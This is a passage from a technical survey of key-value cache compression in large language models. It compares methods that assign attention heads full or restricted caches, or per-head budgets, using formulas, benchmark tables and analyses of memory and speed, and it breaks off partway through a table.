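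Little ordinary text depends on distant words, so Xiao and colleagues insert ten passkeys, each made of 32 random words, at random places in a long text about books. The model has to repeat all ten at the end, which requires information from far back in the text. The texts range from 1,000 tokens to a maximum that depends on the model.

The training loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\;\sum_{j \in \text{passkeys}} \left\lVert H^{(i)}_{\text{full}}[j] - H^{(i)}_{\text{mixed}}[j] \right\rVert^2 \;+\; 0.05 \sum_{h} |\alpha_h|$$

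Here $M$ is the number of training texts, and $H[j]$ is the model's final vector for token $j$, first with full attention and then with the gates. The first part penalises any change in these vectors while the model repeats the passkeys. The second penalises open gates. Lowering a gate by 0.01 reduces the second part by 0.0005, so training lowers the gate unless the first part would rise by more than that. Gates therefore stay high for the heads the model uses to repeat the passkeys and drift towards 0 for the rest. Training takes 2,000 steps, or several hours on eight GPUs.

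An engineer then chooses what share of heads should keep a full cache and sets a threshold $\tau$ to match. Heads with $\alpha > \tau$ become retrieval heads, and all others become streaming heads. For example, if four heads have gates of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.05 and the target is 50%, the first two keep a full cache. The head at 0.3 loses its distant tokens completely, even though its output during training still included some full attention.

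In tests on Mistral-7B, these gates identified retrieval heads much better than attention patterns did, including the patterns RazorAttention uses. Training the gates on passkeys also worked better than training them on ordinary text. Both comparisons tested passkey recall, which favours a method trained on the same task.

*Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) uses the procedure purely to measure how quickly retrieval fails as fewer heads keep their full context. It takes small models with 12 KV heads, ranks the heads by gate value and restricts them one after another, starting with the lowest.

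### Running a model with two kinds of cache

During decoding, each layer keeps a cache that grows with the text for its retrieval heads and one of constant size for its streaming heads. If the two kinds of head were mixed within a layer, the processor would have to collect scattered data at every step. DuoAttention avoids this by rearranging the query, key and value matrices once, before the model is used, so that each layer's retrieval heads come before its streaming heads. The processor can then split each layer's data into two continuous blocks. Reordering the heads doesn't change the model's output as long as the output matrix is reordered to match.

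DuoAttention also reduces work during prefill, which RazorAttention does not. Many systems process a long prompt in chunks to limit peak memory use. After each chunk, DuoAttention cuts the streaming heads' caches back to sinks and recent tokens, so in those heads the next chunk attends only to itself and the few tokens kept. Their computation therefore grows with prompt length times chunk length, instead of with the square of prompt length.

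For a prompt of 320,000 tokens, a full-attention head compares about 51 billion query–key pairs. A streaming head with 64 sinks and 256 recent tokens compares about 5.2 billion when the prompt is processed in chunks of 32,000 tokens, and about 0.74 billion with chunks of 4,000. Retrieval heads keep full attention, so they limit the overall speedup.

### Accuracy at 25% and 50%

Xiao and colleagues tested two long-context models. They kept a full cache for 25% of the heads in Llama-2-7B-32K, which uses ordinary multi-head attention, where every query head has its own keys and values. They kept a full cache for 50% of the heads in the million-token version of Llama-3-8B, which uses grouped-query attention. Grouped models need a full cache for a larger fraction of heads because their query heads share caches. The table shows average scores on 21 LongBench tasks. TOVA is another method that evicts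 tokens according to the attention they receive.

| Method | Llama-2-7B, 25% of the cache | Llama-3-8B, 50% of the cache |
|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 37.52 | 40.08 |
| DuoAttention | 34.49 | 40.21 |
| TOVA | 29.78 | 35.55 |
| H2O | 26.84 | 35.76 |
| StreamingLLM | 27.80 | 32.26 |

Llama-3-8B shows no loss on average, but its results varied by task. Two code-completion tasks improved by 6 and 7 points, while a Chinese news-classification task fell from 38 to 30. Excluding the code tasks, its average fell slightly, from 40.2 to 39.7. Llama-2-7B lost 8% of its score, and on one set of questions about documents it fell from 33.95 to 25.49. Keeping a full cache for a quarter of the heads was not enough to preserve that model's general performance, even though it still did well on needle tests.

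StreamingLLM also does far better here than in the RazorAttention tests, where it lost half or more of the full-cache score. Its results depend heavily on how much text it can keep, so outscoring it means little unless both methods have the same cache budget.

Chunk size also helped DuoAttention. The team used chunks of 32,000 tokens, so prompts up to that length fitted into one chunk. For these prompts, streaming heads could attend to almost the whole prompt during prefill. They lost access to distant tokens only for the last 50 prompt tokens, which the team processed as if the model had generated them, and for the answer. Scores on these prompts therefore reflect the effect of restricted decoding more than that of restricted prefill. Needle tests on Llama-3-8B with texts of up to a million tokens were more demanding, because streaming heads lost distant text after every chunk. The model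 still found needles at all depths.

On short tasks, halving the cache lowered scores only slightly. Llama-3-70B scored 79.35% on MMLU and 47.09% on a programming test, compared with 79.38% and 47.85% with a full cache. StreamingLLM scored only 5.57% on the programming test with the same cache size.

### Why total memory falls by less than half

The largest gains that Xiao and colleagues measured on a single Nvidia A100 GPU were:

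| Gain over full attention | Llama-2-7B, 25% full heads | Llama-3-8B, 50% full heads |
|---|---|---|
| Memory during decoding | 2.55 times less | 1.67 times less |
| Decoding speed | 2.18 times faster | 1.50 times faster |
| Memory during prefill | 2.38 times less | 1.53 times less |
| Prefill speed | 1.73 times faster | 1.63 times faster |

These gains are smaller than the fourfold and twofold reductions in the number of full heads because part of the memory does not shrink. In Llama-3-8B, the full cache for one KV head takes 537 MB for a text of 1,048,576 tokens. If 128 of the 256 KV heads are retrieval heads and keep a full cache, they take 68.7 GB. The other 128 store only 320 tokens each, which takes 0.16 MB per head, or 21 MB in total. The whole cache falls from 137 GB to just under 69 GB, almost exactly half.

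The model's weights still take 16 GB, so total memory falls by 45%, from about 153 GB to 85 GB, which is still more than the 80 GB of a single GPU. The weights make up more of the total on shorter texts. At 131,072 tokens, memory falls by only about a quarter, from 33 GB to 25 GB. The weights limit the gain in decoding speed in the same way.

Llama-2-7B gains more partly because its full cache is wasteful, taking 524,288 bytes per token, four times as much as Llama-3-8B's. Even after DuoAttention removes three quarters of Llama-2-7B's cache, the model still stores as much per token as Llama-3-8B does with a full cache.

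Storing the weights and cache with fewer bits can reduce memory use further. With 8-bit weights and a 4-bit cache, DuoAttention fitted 3.3 million tokens of context for Llama-3-8B on one A100, 6.4 times as many as with full attention and 16-bit numbers. Much of this increase comes from the lower precision, since a 4-bit cache takes a quarter of the space of a 16-bit one.

### Autonomy-of-Heads and frozen weights

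Both earlier methods have to run the model on specially made text. Yang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomy-of-Heads*, published in August, use only the query and key matrices. Leaving position encoding aside, the score that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is

$$x_j^{\top} M_h\, x_i, \qquad M_h = W_K^{\top} W_Q$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the tokens' vectors as they enter the head. All heads in a layer receive the same vectors, so the matrix $M_h$ contains everything that distinguishes one head's scores from another's.

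The matrix works by matching directions in the query token's vector with directions in the key token's vector. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, lists these pairs of directions and gives each a strength $\sigma_k$. Yang and colleagues divide the strengths by their sum to get shares $p_k$ and then calculate the *effective rank*:

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\right)$$

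The effective rank is roughly the number of directions that matter. Four equally strong directions give an effective rank of 4, while shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give about 1.2. Heads with a low effective rank are treated as retrieval heads, and those with a high one as streaming heads. The calculation takes little compute because a 128 by 128 matrix gives the same strengths as the full matrix, which is 3,584 by 3,584 in Qwen2.5-7B.

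For grouped-query attention, the method averages the effective ranks of the query heads that share a KV head. It then keeps the same share of KV heads in every layer. DuoAttention instead uses one threshold for the whole model, so some layers can have more retrieval heads than others.

Yang and colleagues compared the methods on LongBench, keeping a full cache for half of the KV heads and only 128 sink tokens and 256 recent tokens for each of the others.

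| Heads that keep a full cache | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 39.10 | 48.65 | 37.94 |
| Half, lowest effective rank | 38.78 | 47.55 | 34.95 |
| Half, chosen by DuoAttention | 36.68 | 45.81 | 27.54 |
| Half, at random | 29.53 | 30.89 | 25.57 |
| Half, highest effective rank | 21.45 | 23.31 | 23.52 |

Choosing heads by the reversed ranking gives worse results than choosing them at random in all three models, so effective rank identifies heads that need distant text. The loss is small in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B but reaches 3 points in Qwen2.5-7B, which has only four KV heads per layer, each shared by seven query heads.

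The lead over DuoAttention is less certain. In Qwen2.5-7B, DuoAttention scores only 2 points more than a random choice of heads, but Xiao and colleagues found no average loss in a Llama-3 model with the same share of full heads. DuoAttention may suit Qwen2.5-7B poorly, or its gates may not have trained well in this comparison.

It is also unclear why effective rank works. Yang and colleagues argue that a retrieval head relies on a few strong matching directions, while a streaming head has no dominant one. But a head that sends most of its attention to a sink could also rely on one strong direction, because the sink's key is nearly the same in every text. Choosing heads by stable rank, a similar measure of concentration that gives more weight to the strongest direction, scored only 32.46 on Llama-3.1-8B, close to the score for choosing heads at random. The explanation does not account for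 such a large difference between the two measures, so the support for effective rank is mainly empirical.

Leaving out position encoding seems to make little difference. When Yang and colleagues added the rotation for distances of up to 128,000 tokens, the new ranking had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the original in all three models.

Restricting half the heads of Llama-3.1-8B cut its cache at 256,000 tokens from 34.4 GB to 17.2 GB, as expected. The reported decoding speed rose 5.17 times, but halving the cache can at most double the speed if reading data is the bottleneck. Decoding was already 2.08 times faster at 4,000 tokens, where the full cache takes about 0.5 GB and the weights take 16 GB, so some of the gain must come from other differences between the two programs.

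### Do the methods choose the same heads?

Yang and colleagues give only indirect evidence that Autonomy-of-Heads agrees with DuoAttention or RazorAttention, since they did not count how many heads receive the same label. In Qwen2.5-7B, heads with a low effective rank tend to attend to more distant tokens, and this pattern is stable between 4,000 and 100,000 tokens of context. In Llama-3.1-8B, restricting the heads with the lowest effective rank first made passkey recall collapse quickly, while starting with the highest had little effect. The labels therefore predict the kind of damage that DuoAttention measures, but the two methods could still label many heads differently.

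Even a direct count of matching labels would need a baseline, because two methods that each choose half the heads at random agree on half of the labels on average. Autonomy-of-Heads keeps the same share of heads in every layer, so its list must differ from DuoAttention's if DuoAttention's gates select a larger share of heads in some layers than in others.

Ghaddar and colleagues compared the lists of heads directly, though without DuoAttention or Autonomy-of-Heads. RazorAttention's list most resembled the list from a method that ranks heads by their estimated effect on the model's loss, and these two also performed best among the fixed rankings. Methods with similar accuracy generally shared more heads. The two attention-based scores that Bayram tested had a rank correlation of only 0.54 in OLMo-2-7B, and the number of heads above the threshold ranged from 81 to 95 depending on the test texts.

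A head's importance can also depend on which other heads have already lost their full caches. If two heads can each fetch the same detail, restricting either one alone does no harm, so both look like streaming heads, but restricting both loses the detail. Ghaddar and colleagues' own method, BOSCH, therefore tests combinations of heads on needle tasks and repeats the search for each target share of restricted heads. Of the heads it restricted when the target was a quarter, 26% to 30% were no longer restricted when the target was half. A fixed ranking would give 0%, and two random choices would give 50%. Some of this difference may come from chance in the search, but BOSCH also scored higher than every fixed ranking. With half the heads restricted, Qwen3-8B scored 41.8 on LongBench using BOSCH, compared with 29.2 using RazorAttention's ranking.

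A head's importance also varies with the task. *PeekKV* (2026) reports that retrieval heads matter most when a model has to recall details, but other heads can be just as important on different tasks. The most important heads can also change between prefill and decoding of the same input. RazorAttention selects heads using repeated tokens, and DuoAttention uses passkeys. Both test exact recall, so neither method can directly detect a head that needs distant text for another purpose.

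## Should each head get its own cache budget?

RazorAttention and DuoAttention sort heads into two groups, so a head keeps either every token or little more than sinks and recent text. Other methods give each head its own *cache budget*, the number of past tokens whose keys and values it may keep, which can fall between these extremes. Some set the budgets once for a model, and others set them for each input. The methods also differ in which heads get larger budgets.

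### FastGen and a rule for each head

The earliest of these methods, FastGen, gives each head a rule instead of a number. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Model Tells You What to Discard*, defined five rules, each of which keeps more than the one before:

1. Keep only special tokens, such as the one that marks the beginning of the text.
2. Keep punctuation as well.
3. Add the tokens that have received the most attention so far.
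4. Add the most recent tokens.
5. Keep everything.

After reading the prompt, FastGen compares each head's full attention weights with the weights it would have under each rule. It then picks the rule that uses the least cache memory while reproducing the full weights closely enough, for example to within 5%. In the 65-billion-parameter version of Llama 1, most heads in the middle layers needed only special tokens, as expected of heads with a strong sink. More heads in the first and last layers needed the full cache.

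Ge and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers written with and without FastGen. If FastGen does no harm, its answers should win about 50% of the time. With the 65-billion-parameter model, FastGen cut the cache from 21.5 to 13.8 GB and won 49.8% of the time. The smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, tolerated less compression. It won 47.4% of the time when it lost a sixth of its cache and only 30.8% when it lost more than half.

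FastGen chooses the rules once, so it relies on each head's attention pattern staying stable while the model writes its answer. Ge and colleagues checked this on mathematics problems and found only modest fluctuations, but they looked no further than the 30th generated token.

Methods that delete particular tokens after the prompt make a stronger assumption, that the tokens important at that point will stay important. Feng, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Taming the Fragility of KV Cache Eviction in LLM Inference*, tested this assumption while Llama-3.1-8B summarised a government report. They scored each token by its attention weight times the length of its value vector, and kept the half of the cache that scored highest for one earlier token. This half held 92% of the total score on average during generation, but only 34% at the worst step. Most of the sharp drops came between steps 150 and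 320, long after FastGen's check ended. Averaging the scores over 32 earlier tokens did not help, and the share at the worst step was 33%. Using each token's highest score instead of its average, and raising very low scores to a minimum, increased that share to 61%.

### Ada-KV and the attention a layer loses

Feng, Lv and colleagues (2024), in *Ada-KV*, derived budgets from a limit on the damage that eviction can do. Suppose a layer has $h$ heads, and $A_{ij}$ is the weight that head $i$ gives to token $j$. If $y$ is the layer's attention output with a full cache and $\hat y$ is its output after eviction, then

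$$\lVert y - \hat y \rVert_1 \;\le\; 2C\left(h - \sum_{i=1}^{h}\;\sum_{j \in \text{kept}_i} A_{ij}\right)$$

The constant $C$ is the most that any stored token could add to the output if it received all of a head's attention. Each head's attention weights sum to one, so the bracket is the attention that went to deleted tokens. The factor of 2 arises because eviction changes the weights twice. The deleted tokens lose their share, and the softmax then spreads the same amount over the remaining tokens.

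To make the limit as low as possible, a layer should keep the entries with the largest weights, whichever heads they belong to. For example, suppose a layer has two heads and room for four entries. Head A gives its four tokens weights of 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, and head B gives each of its four tokens a weight of 0.25.

| Division of the four entries | Head A keeps | Head B keeps | Attention kept, out of 2 | Limit on the damage |
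|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two for each head | 0.90 + 0.05 | 0.25 + 0.25 | 1.45 | 1.10$C$ |
| Best four overall | 0.90 | 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 | 1.65 | 0.70$C$ |

Head A's second entry is worth only 0.05, so giving its slot to head B gains 0.20. Ada-KV does this for all the heads in a layer, using their average attention from the last 32 tokens of the prompt, so heads that spread their attention widely get larger budgets.

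Feng and colleagues acknowledge that lowering the limit does not guarantee less damage, but the measured change in the output fell for most of their test inputs. To protect heads with very small budgets, their published formula sets each head's final budget to 0.2 times its adaptive budget plus 0.8 times an equal share. This would give the two heads 1.8 and 2.2 entries instead of 1 and 3. If the tests followed this formula, they measured a mild version of the idea.

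Feng and colleagues combined Ada-KV with SnapKV, which normally gives every head the same budget. They tested SnapKV with and without Ada-KV on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two conditions. In the first, the prompt included the question during compression. In the second, they compressed the document before asking the question, as happens when a user asks several questions about one file.

RULER is a set of 13 artificial tasks, mostly variations on the needle test. With texts of 16,000 tokens and the question hidden, Ada-KV raised the average score from 44.0 to 53.3 when the model kept 20% of its cache, and from 87.6 to 92.7 when it kept 80%. On one of the harder needle tasks, the score at 80% rose from 62.4 to 97.6.

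The gains on LongBench, which has more natural tasks, were much smaller. The table shows averages over 16 datasets.

| Entries per head | Question | SnapKV | SnapKV with Ada-KV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | Visible | 42.03 | 42.81 |
| 128 | Hidden | 26.26 | 27.06 |
| 1,024 | Visible | 47.84 | 48.16 |
| 1,024 | Hidden | 37.56 | 37.99 |
| Full cache | – | 49.20 | – |

Ada-KV adds less than one point in every row, while hiding the question lowers scores by 10 to 16 points. On these tasks, access to the question matters far more than how a layer divides its cache budget among its heads.

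### HeadKV and a score for reasoning

Ada-KV compares heads only within a layer. HeadKV, which Fu, Cai and colleagues (2024) presented in *Not All Heads Matter*, gives every head in the model a fixed score in advance and moves budget between layers too. The original copying score for retrieval heads was a poor basis for setting these budgets because it can't rank the many heads that score zero.

Fu and colleagues therefore changed both the needle and the score. Their needle contains a fact to reason from and two possible answers. The model might have to work out whether John or Mary is younger and then name that person's favourite thing, while the other person's favourite serves as a wrong answer. If $N$ is the length of the inserted answer and $c$ is the set of tokens in the correct one, the score of head $h$ is

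$$S_h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\;\sum_{j \,\in\, \text{top}_N(t)\,\cap\, c} \alpha^{(h)}_{tj}$$

where $\text{top}_N(t)$ is the set of $N$ tokens that receive the most attention at step $t$. A head earns credit for all the attention it gives to the correct answer among those tokens, even if a sink receives more.

HeadKV then moves part of each head's equal budget into a common pool and divides the pool in proportion to the scores. Suppose 1,024 heads start with 128 entries each, and half of each budget goes into the pool. A head that scores zero keeps 64 entries. A head with 0.5% of the total score receives 328 of the 65,536 entries in the pool and ends up with 392. Within each head, HeadKV uses the last eight tokens of the prompt to choose which entries to keep, as in SnapKV.

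The table shows average scores on six sets of questions about documents, with an average budget of 128 cache entries per head, or about 1.5% of the text.

| Division of the budget | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 32.90 | 32.98 |
| Equal (SnapKV) | 26.43 | 26.65 |
| Ada-KV | 28.52 | 28.09 |
| HeadKV, copying score | 30.38 | 31.01 |
| HeadKV, new score with the old needles | 31.04 | 31.02 |
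| HeadKV, new score with the new needles | 32.00 | 31.41 |

HeadKV recovers most of the loss in both models. Much of the gain comes from dividing the budget across the whole model, since HeadKV beats Ada-KV even with the sparse copying score. The new score and needles add 1.6 points in Llama but only 0.4 in Mistral. The comparison favours HeadKV somewhat, because Fu and colleagues tried eight sizes for the common pool and reported the best result. The choice of method matters much less at 1,024 entries, where Llama scores 31.65 with SnapKV and 32.95 with HeadKV.

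Another method, which gives each head its own fixed budget, shows a similar dependence on cache size. *ARC-KV* (2026) reports that giving all heads equal budgets instead lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on a reading test by 16.2 percentage points when the model kept 2% of its cache. Across the cache sizes tested, from 1% to 20%, the smallest loss was 1.7 points.

### ChampionKV and the highest attention weight

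HeadKV requires a round of needle tests for each new model. *ChampionKV* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) replaces the tests with a single number for each head, calculated from the prompt. This number is the highest average attention weight that the prompt's last 32 tokens give to any earlier token. A high maximum suggests that the head concentrates on a few tokens and needs little cache. ChampionKV gives every head at least 20% of an equal share of the cache budget and divides the rest in inverse proportion to each head's maximum.

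Heads A and B from the earlier example have maxima of 0.90 and 0.25. With an average budget of 100 entries, each first gets a guaranteed 20. The remaining 160 are split in the ratio 1/0.90 to 1/0.25, so head A gets about 55 entries in total and head B about 145. A head whose maximum is below 0.01 keeps only its guaranteed share, because the inverse would otherwise give it a huge budget. Less than 2% of heads in the two smaller models tested were below this threshold.

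On Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, ChampionKV outperformed SnapKV at every budget. With 64 entries per head, its LongBench average was 41.78, above SnapKV's 40.06 but below Ada-KV's 42.74. With 512 entries, it averaged 47.61, slightly above Ada-KV's 47.50.

The results for models with 7 and 8 billion parameters do not support ChampionKV. Chen and colleagues compared it with the original compressors task by task, and it won fewer than half of the LongBench comparisons. Ada-KV had the best average in seven of the eight combinations of small model and budget. ChampionKV is simpler than Ada-KV's selection across heads, but so far its clear gains come from one large model. The tests did not include HeadKV.

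### Distance-KV and heads that retrieve at some distances

All these methods give a head one budget or one score for the whole text. Shang, Huang and colleagues (September 2026) found in *Distance-KV* that a head's ability to retrieve can depend on how far back the answer is. They hid access codes and short phrases at different distances in filler text, then checked how often the right token was among the five that a head attended to most. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, head 22 in layer 2 did better at short distances and head 8 in layer 21 did better at long ones. Other heads did best at distances in between.

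Distance-KV therefore divides the text into blocks of 128 tokens, counted back from the end, and decides separately for each head and block whether to keep the cache entries. Llama-3.1-8B with a context of about 131,000 tokens requires roughly a million decisions. Shang and colleagues learned these decisions from artificial retrieval tasks without changing the model, then kept the best 20% of head-block pairs. Every head also keeps the first 128 and last 1,024 tokens. The resulting pattern is the same for every text and question.

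Four query heads share each KV head in this model, so the cache shrinks to 35% of its full size rather than 20%. If each head's blocks were picked at random, the four heads together would need 59% of the full cache, so heads that share a cache tend to attend at the same distances.

Shang and colleagues tested whether distance matters by comparing several patterns that use the same amount of memory, all at the same stage of training. The scores are averages on RULER with texts of 128,000 tokens.

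| What the pattern can vary | Score |
|---|---|
| Heads only: each keeps all blocks or none | 44.5 |
| Distances only: the same blocks for every head in a layer | 12.7 |
| Both, but with each head's blocks shuffled | 54.7 |
| Both, as trained | 63.7 |

In the third row, each head keeps the right number of blocks but at the wrong distances, and the model still scores 10 points higher than with an all-or-nothing choice. About half of the 19-point gain therefore comes from letting heads keep part of the text, and the rest from choosing the right distances.

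The finished pattern scored 71.6, compared with 74.0 for the full cache and 67.1 for DuoAttention, which kept a larger cache. Distance-KV's biggest lead over another method, 9.3 points, is harder to interpret because it comes from Qwen2.5-7B at 128,000 tokens, where the full cache scored only 23.5 on the same measure and most compressed versions scored far higher.

### Two types of head or a sliding scale?

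Distance-KV learned patterns in which 62% to 78% of heads kept some distances and dropped others. If heads divided strictly into retrieval heads and streaming heads, nearly all of them would be at one extreme or the other. This is evidence against using these two types to describe how heads work, though the training tasks tested only exact recall.

The amount of cache a head needs also changes with the input. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Gating Mechanism of KV Cache Eviction*, tested this on RULER with Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, keeping a quarter of the cache. Equal budgets scored 58.9, while budgets calculated for each input scored 67.6. When they shuffled the calculated budgets among the heads, the score fell to 57.1, so unequal budgets help only if the larger ones go to the right heads. Giving each head its own fixed budget also beat equal budgets, so some differences between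 heads are stable across inputs, but fixed budgets cannot adapt when the input changes.

The methods also differ in how much cache they give retrieval heads. HeadKV gives them more because they find answers. Ada-KV and ChampionKV may give them less, because a head that has found its answer concentrates on a few tokens, as head A does. Both choices can be sensible. Once the question is in the prompt, a retrieval head may need only the few entries that answer it. Before then, it might need any entry, so RazorAttention and DuoAttention keep them all for that situation. Dividing heads into two types therefore simplifies differences that are graded and depend partly on the input, but it remains a reasonable choice when later questions are unknown.

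### When a later question needs deleted text

One LongBench task gives the model 30 passages and a summary, and asks which passage the summary describes. In Feng, Lv and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using SnapKV with 128 cache entries per head was right 99.5% of the time when the summary was available during compression. When the summary came after compression, accuracy fell to 5.5%, little better than guessing. Ada-KV did not help, scoring 4.0%. Even with 1,024 entries, SnapKV reached only 56.0% and Ada-KV 53.5%.

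Better budgets can't fix this, because the wrong tokens are being chosen. The choice is based on the end of the document, which can't be used to predict a later question. Gu, Yang and colleagues argue that eviction should delete entries whose information can be recovered from the remaining ones, whatever the next question is. Under that rule, a password that appears only once should be kept, because the other entries can't supply it.

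Methods that don't use the question avoid the sudden collapse but still lose details. On SCBench, which asks several questions in turn about one compressed text, Shang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 49.8 with its full cache, 41.0 with Distance-KV and 40.0 with DuoAttention. Distance-KV did not lower the score on multiple-choice questions about the text (70.3, against 69.4 with the full cache), but it lowered the score for looking up a value by its key from 80.4 to 56.8. DuoAttention scored only 58.4 on the same lookup task, even though half of its heads still held every token.

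## How much is saved once memory peaks, speed and retraining are counted?

A quoted compression ratio usually describes the size of the cache after eviction, when the model starts to write its answer. It leaves out the memory needed to process the prompt, the gain in speed and any extra training required. A method can delete most of the cache and still need nearly as much GPU memory as before.

### Memory can peak before eviction

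SnapKV evicts cache entries only after prefill, when the model already holds the full cache. *When to Evict, Not What to Keep* (2026) reports peak memory for a model with 14.96 GiB of weights. Excluding the weights, the peak was 6.58 GiB with the full cache and 5.69 GiB with SnapKV. With the weights included, SnapKV lowered the peak by only 4%.

How a program stores the cache can matter more than what it deletes. Some research code copies each KV head's data for every query head that shares it, so that each query head can keep different tokens. In the code behind these measurements, copying increased the prompt's cache from 0.95 to 3.79 GiB. That code has to delete three quarters of its entries to match the size of an ordinary full cache.

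### The KV footprint

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Cache Me If You Can*, proposed a measure that depends on both the number of cache entries and how long the model holds them. At each token of the prompt and the answer, they count the entries that the model has not yet deleted, whether or not it uses them at that step. The KV footprint is the sum of these counts divided by the sum for a full cache:

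$$\text{KV footprint} = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T} n_t}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} t}$$

Here $T$ is the total number of tokens and $n_t$ is the average number of entries per head at token $t$. Suppose a prompt has six tokens, the answer has two, and a method keeps only two of the prompt's entries for decoding. The table compares eviction at the end of the prompt with eviction after every three prompt tokens.

| Entries held at token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Sum | Footprint |
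|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 36 | 100% |
| Evict after the prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 28 | 77.8% |
| Evict after every three prompt tokens | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 25 | 69.4% |

Both methods finish with half the entries of a full cache, but the one that evicts earlier has a smaller footprint. The difference is much greater when the prompt is long and the answer is short. If a model deletes 90% of its cache entries after processing a 100,000-token prompt and then writes 100 tokens, its footprint falls by only about 0.2%.

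The measure counts every token as one time step, although a model processes many prompt tokens at once and generates answer tokens one by one. It therefore gives decoding less weight than measured running time would. Bhaskar and colleagues call the measure idealised, but it ranked methods in roughly the same order as their measurements of memory and speed.

Because a small footprint is useful only if the model still performs well, the team compared methods by their *critical footprint*, the smallest footprint at which a model keeps at least 90% of its full-cache score.

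### PruLong

Bhaskar and colleagues also developed PruLong, which sorts heads into the same two groups as DuoAttention. But it trains the gates on next-token prediction in long natural texts, such as books and code repositories, instead of training them to preserve the model's vectors on passkeys.

DuoAttention learns gate values that can fall between 0 and 1, then rounds them. To avoid this rounding, PruLong learns the probability that each gate is open and samples gate values during training, most of them close to 0 or 1. A penalty moves the share of streaming heads towards a chosen target. The model's weights stay frozen, and training takes 1,000 steps of about a million tokens each.

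The team tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 21 datasets, most with inputs of about 100,000 tokens. They estimated the critical footprints in the table by interpolating between tested settings. PyramidKV selects tokens much as SnapKV does but gives later layers smaller budgets.

| Task | DuoAttention | PruLong | PyramidKV, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 58% | 46% | 64% |
| Questions with retrieved passages | 49% | 37% | under 34% |
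| Re-ranking | 69% | 61% | 94% |
| Learning from examples in the prompt | 49% | 38% | under 36% |
| Questions about long documents | 60% | 49% | under 35% |
| Summarising | 63% | 59% | 49% |
| Extracting tables from web pages | 87% | 83% | 97% |
| Travel planning | 91% | 93% | over 98% |

The 12% reduction that the paper reports for PruLong is a drop of 12 percentage points on recall tasks, from 58% to 46%, or about a fifth in relative terms. No method saved much on travel planning, and the results cover only one model.

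PyramidKV normally evicts cache entries after processing the whole prompt, so Bhaskar and colleagues adapted it to evict after each chunk. They also appended the last 64 tokens of the prompt to every chunk so that the question could guide each eviction. Without those tokens, PyramidKV's critical footprint for recall was over 93%. The adapted version therefore depends on having the question in advance, as SnapKV does.

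Both the training goal and the training text contributed to PruLong's results. With the full cache, the model scored 95.2 on recall. With 70% of heads restricted and chunks of 8,000 tokens, it scored 91.4 with PruLong and 49.2 with DuoAttention. Training PruLong on DuoAttention's passkeys lowered its score to 65.2, and training DuoAttention on PruLong's natural texts lowered its score to 38.6.

Smaller chunks lead to earlier eviction and a smaller memory footprint, but reducing chunk size from 32,000 to 8,000 tokens lowered the performance of both methods by up to 20%.

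### Why a smaller cache may not be faster

Many papers measure speed with simple research software on one GPU. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Key-Value Cache Compression Techniques for Large Language Model Serving*, tested compression under conditions closer to commercial use. On one GPU, StreamingLLM and H2O each decoded 1.34 times as fast as the full cache. On four GPUs, StreamingLLM decoded at 0.97 times the speed of the full cache and H2O at 0.85 times. Each GPU has less data to read when there are four, so shrinking the cache helps less.

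Compression can also change the length of answers. With four compression methods, 21% to 27% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers became at least 50% longer. The model has to decode at least 1.5 times as fast to finish such an answer in the original time. Slightly changing the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, lengthened 28% to 31% of answers by at least as much, so the lengthening alone doesn't show that compression makes answers longer. But compression halved the length of only 7% to 17% of answers, while the temperature changes halved about 21%, which suggests that compression does tend to lengthen them.

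Giving heads caches of different lengths also makes memory harder to free. Serving software often divides the cache into pages, and *Tangram* (2026) describes a common layout in which one page holds several consecutive tokens for all layers and heads. In Llama-3-8B, a page of 16 tokens takes 2.1 MB. If even one of the 256 KV heads still uses those tokens, the software cannot free the page.

Uneven cache lengths can also waste processor time. According to *Flux Attention* (2026), the processor units that handle heads with short caches finish early and wait for those handling retrieval heads in the same layer. *S-HPLB* (2026) describes the same problem between GPUs when each handles different heads.

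### ZigzagAttention and separate layers

DuoAttention groups each layer's heads by type but still runs attention twice per layer, once for retrieval heads and once for streaming heads. Liu, Zhang and Song (2025), in *ZIGZAGATTENTION*, argue that the extra memory access and indexing slow decoding. Their method makes all the heads in a layer the same type, so each layer runs attention only once.

ZigzagAttention starts from DuoAttention's trained gates. Turning a retrieval head into a streaming head costs its gate value $\alpha$, and the reverse change earns a small credit of $\omega\alpha$. For layer $i$, this amounts to a score of

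$$c_i = \sum_{j \in \text{retrieval}} \alpha_{ij} + \omega \sum_{j \in \text{streaming}} \alpha_{ij}$$

The layers with the lowest scores become streaming layers. With $\omega = 0.1$, a layer with two retrieval heads at 0.9 and 0.6 and two streaming heads at 0.3 and 0.05 scores 1.535. Liu and colleagues searched combinations of layers in about seven minutes, but sorting the layers by this score gives the same result.

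On the million-token version of Llama-3-8B with half its heads restricted, ZigzagAttention decoded faster than DuoAttention at every output length tested, while prefill speed was about the same. The largest reported decoding speedup was 37%, for 1,000 tokens generated after a 16,000-token prompt, but the text does not specify whether the comparison is with DuoAttention or the full cache. The advantage shrank as outputs got longer.

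The table shows LongBench scores, with the last two rows calculated from the results for individual tasks.

| Tasks | Full cache | DuoAttention | ZigzagAttention |
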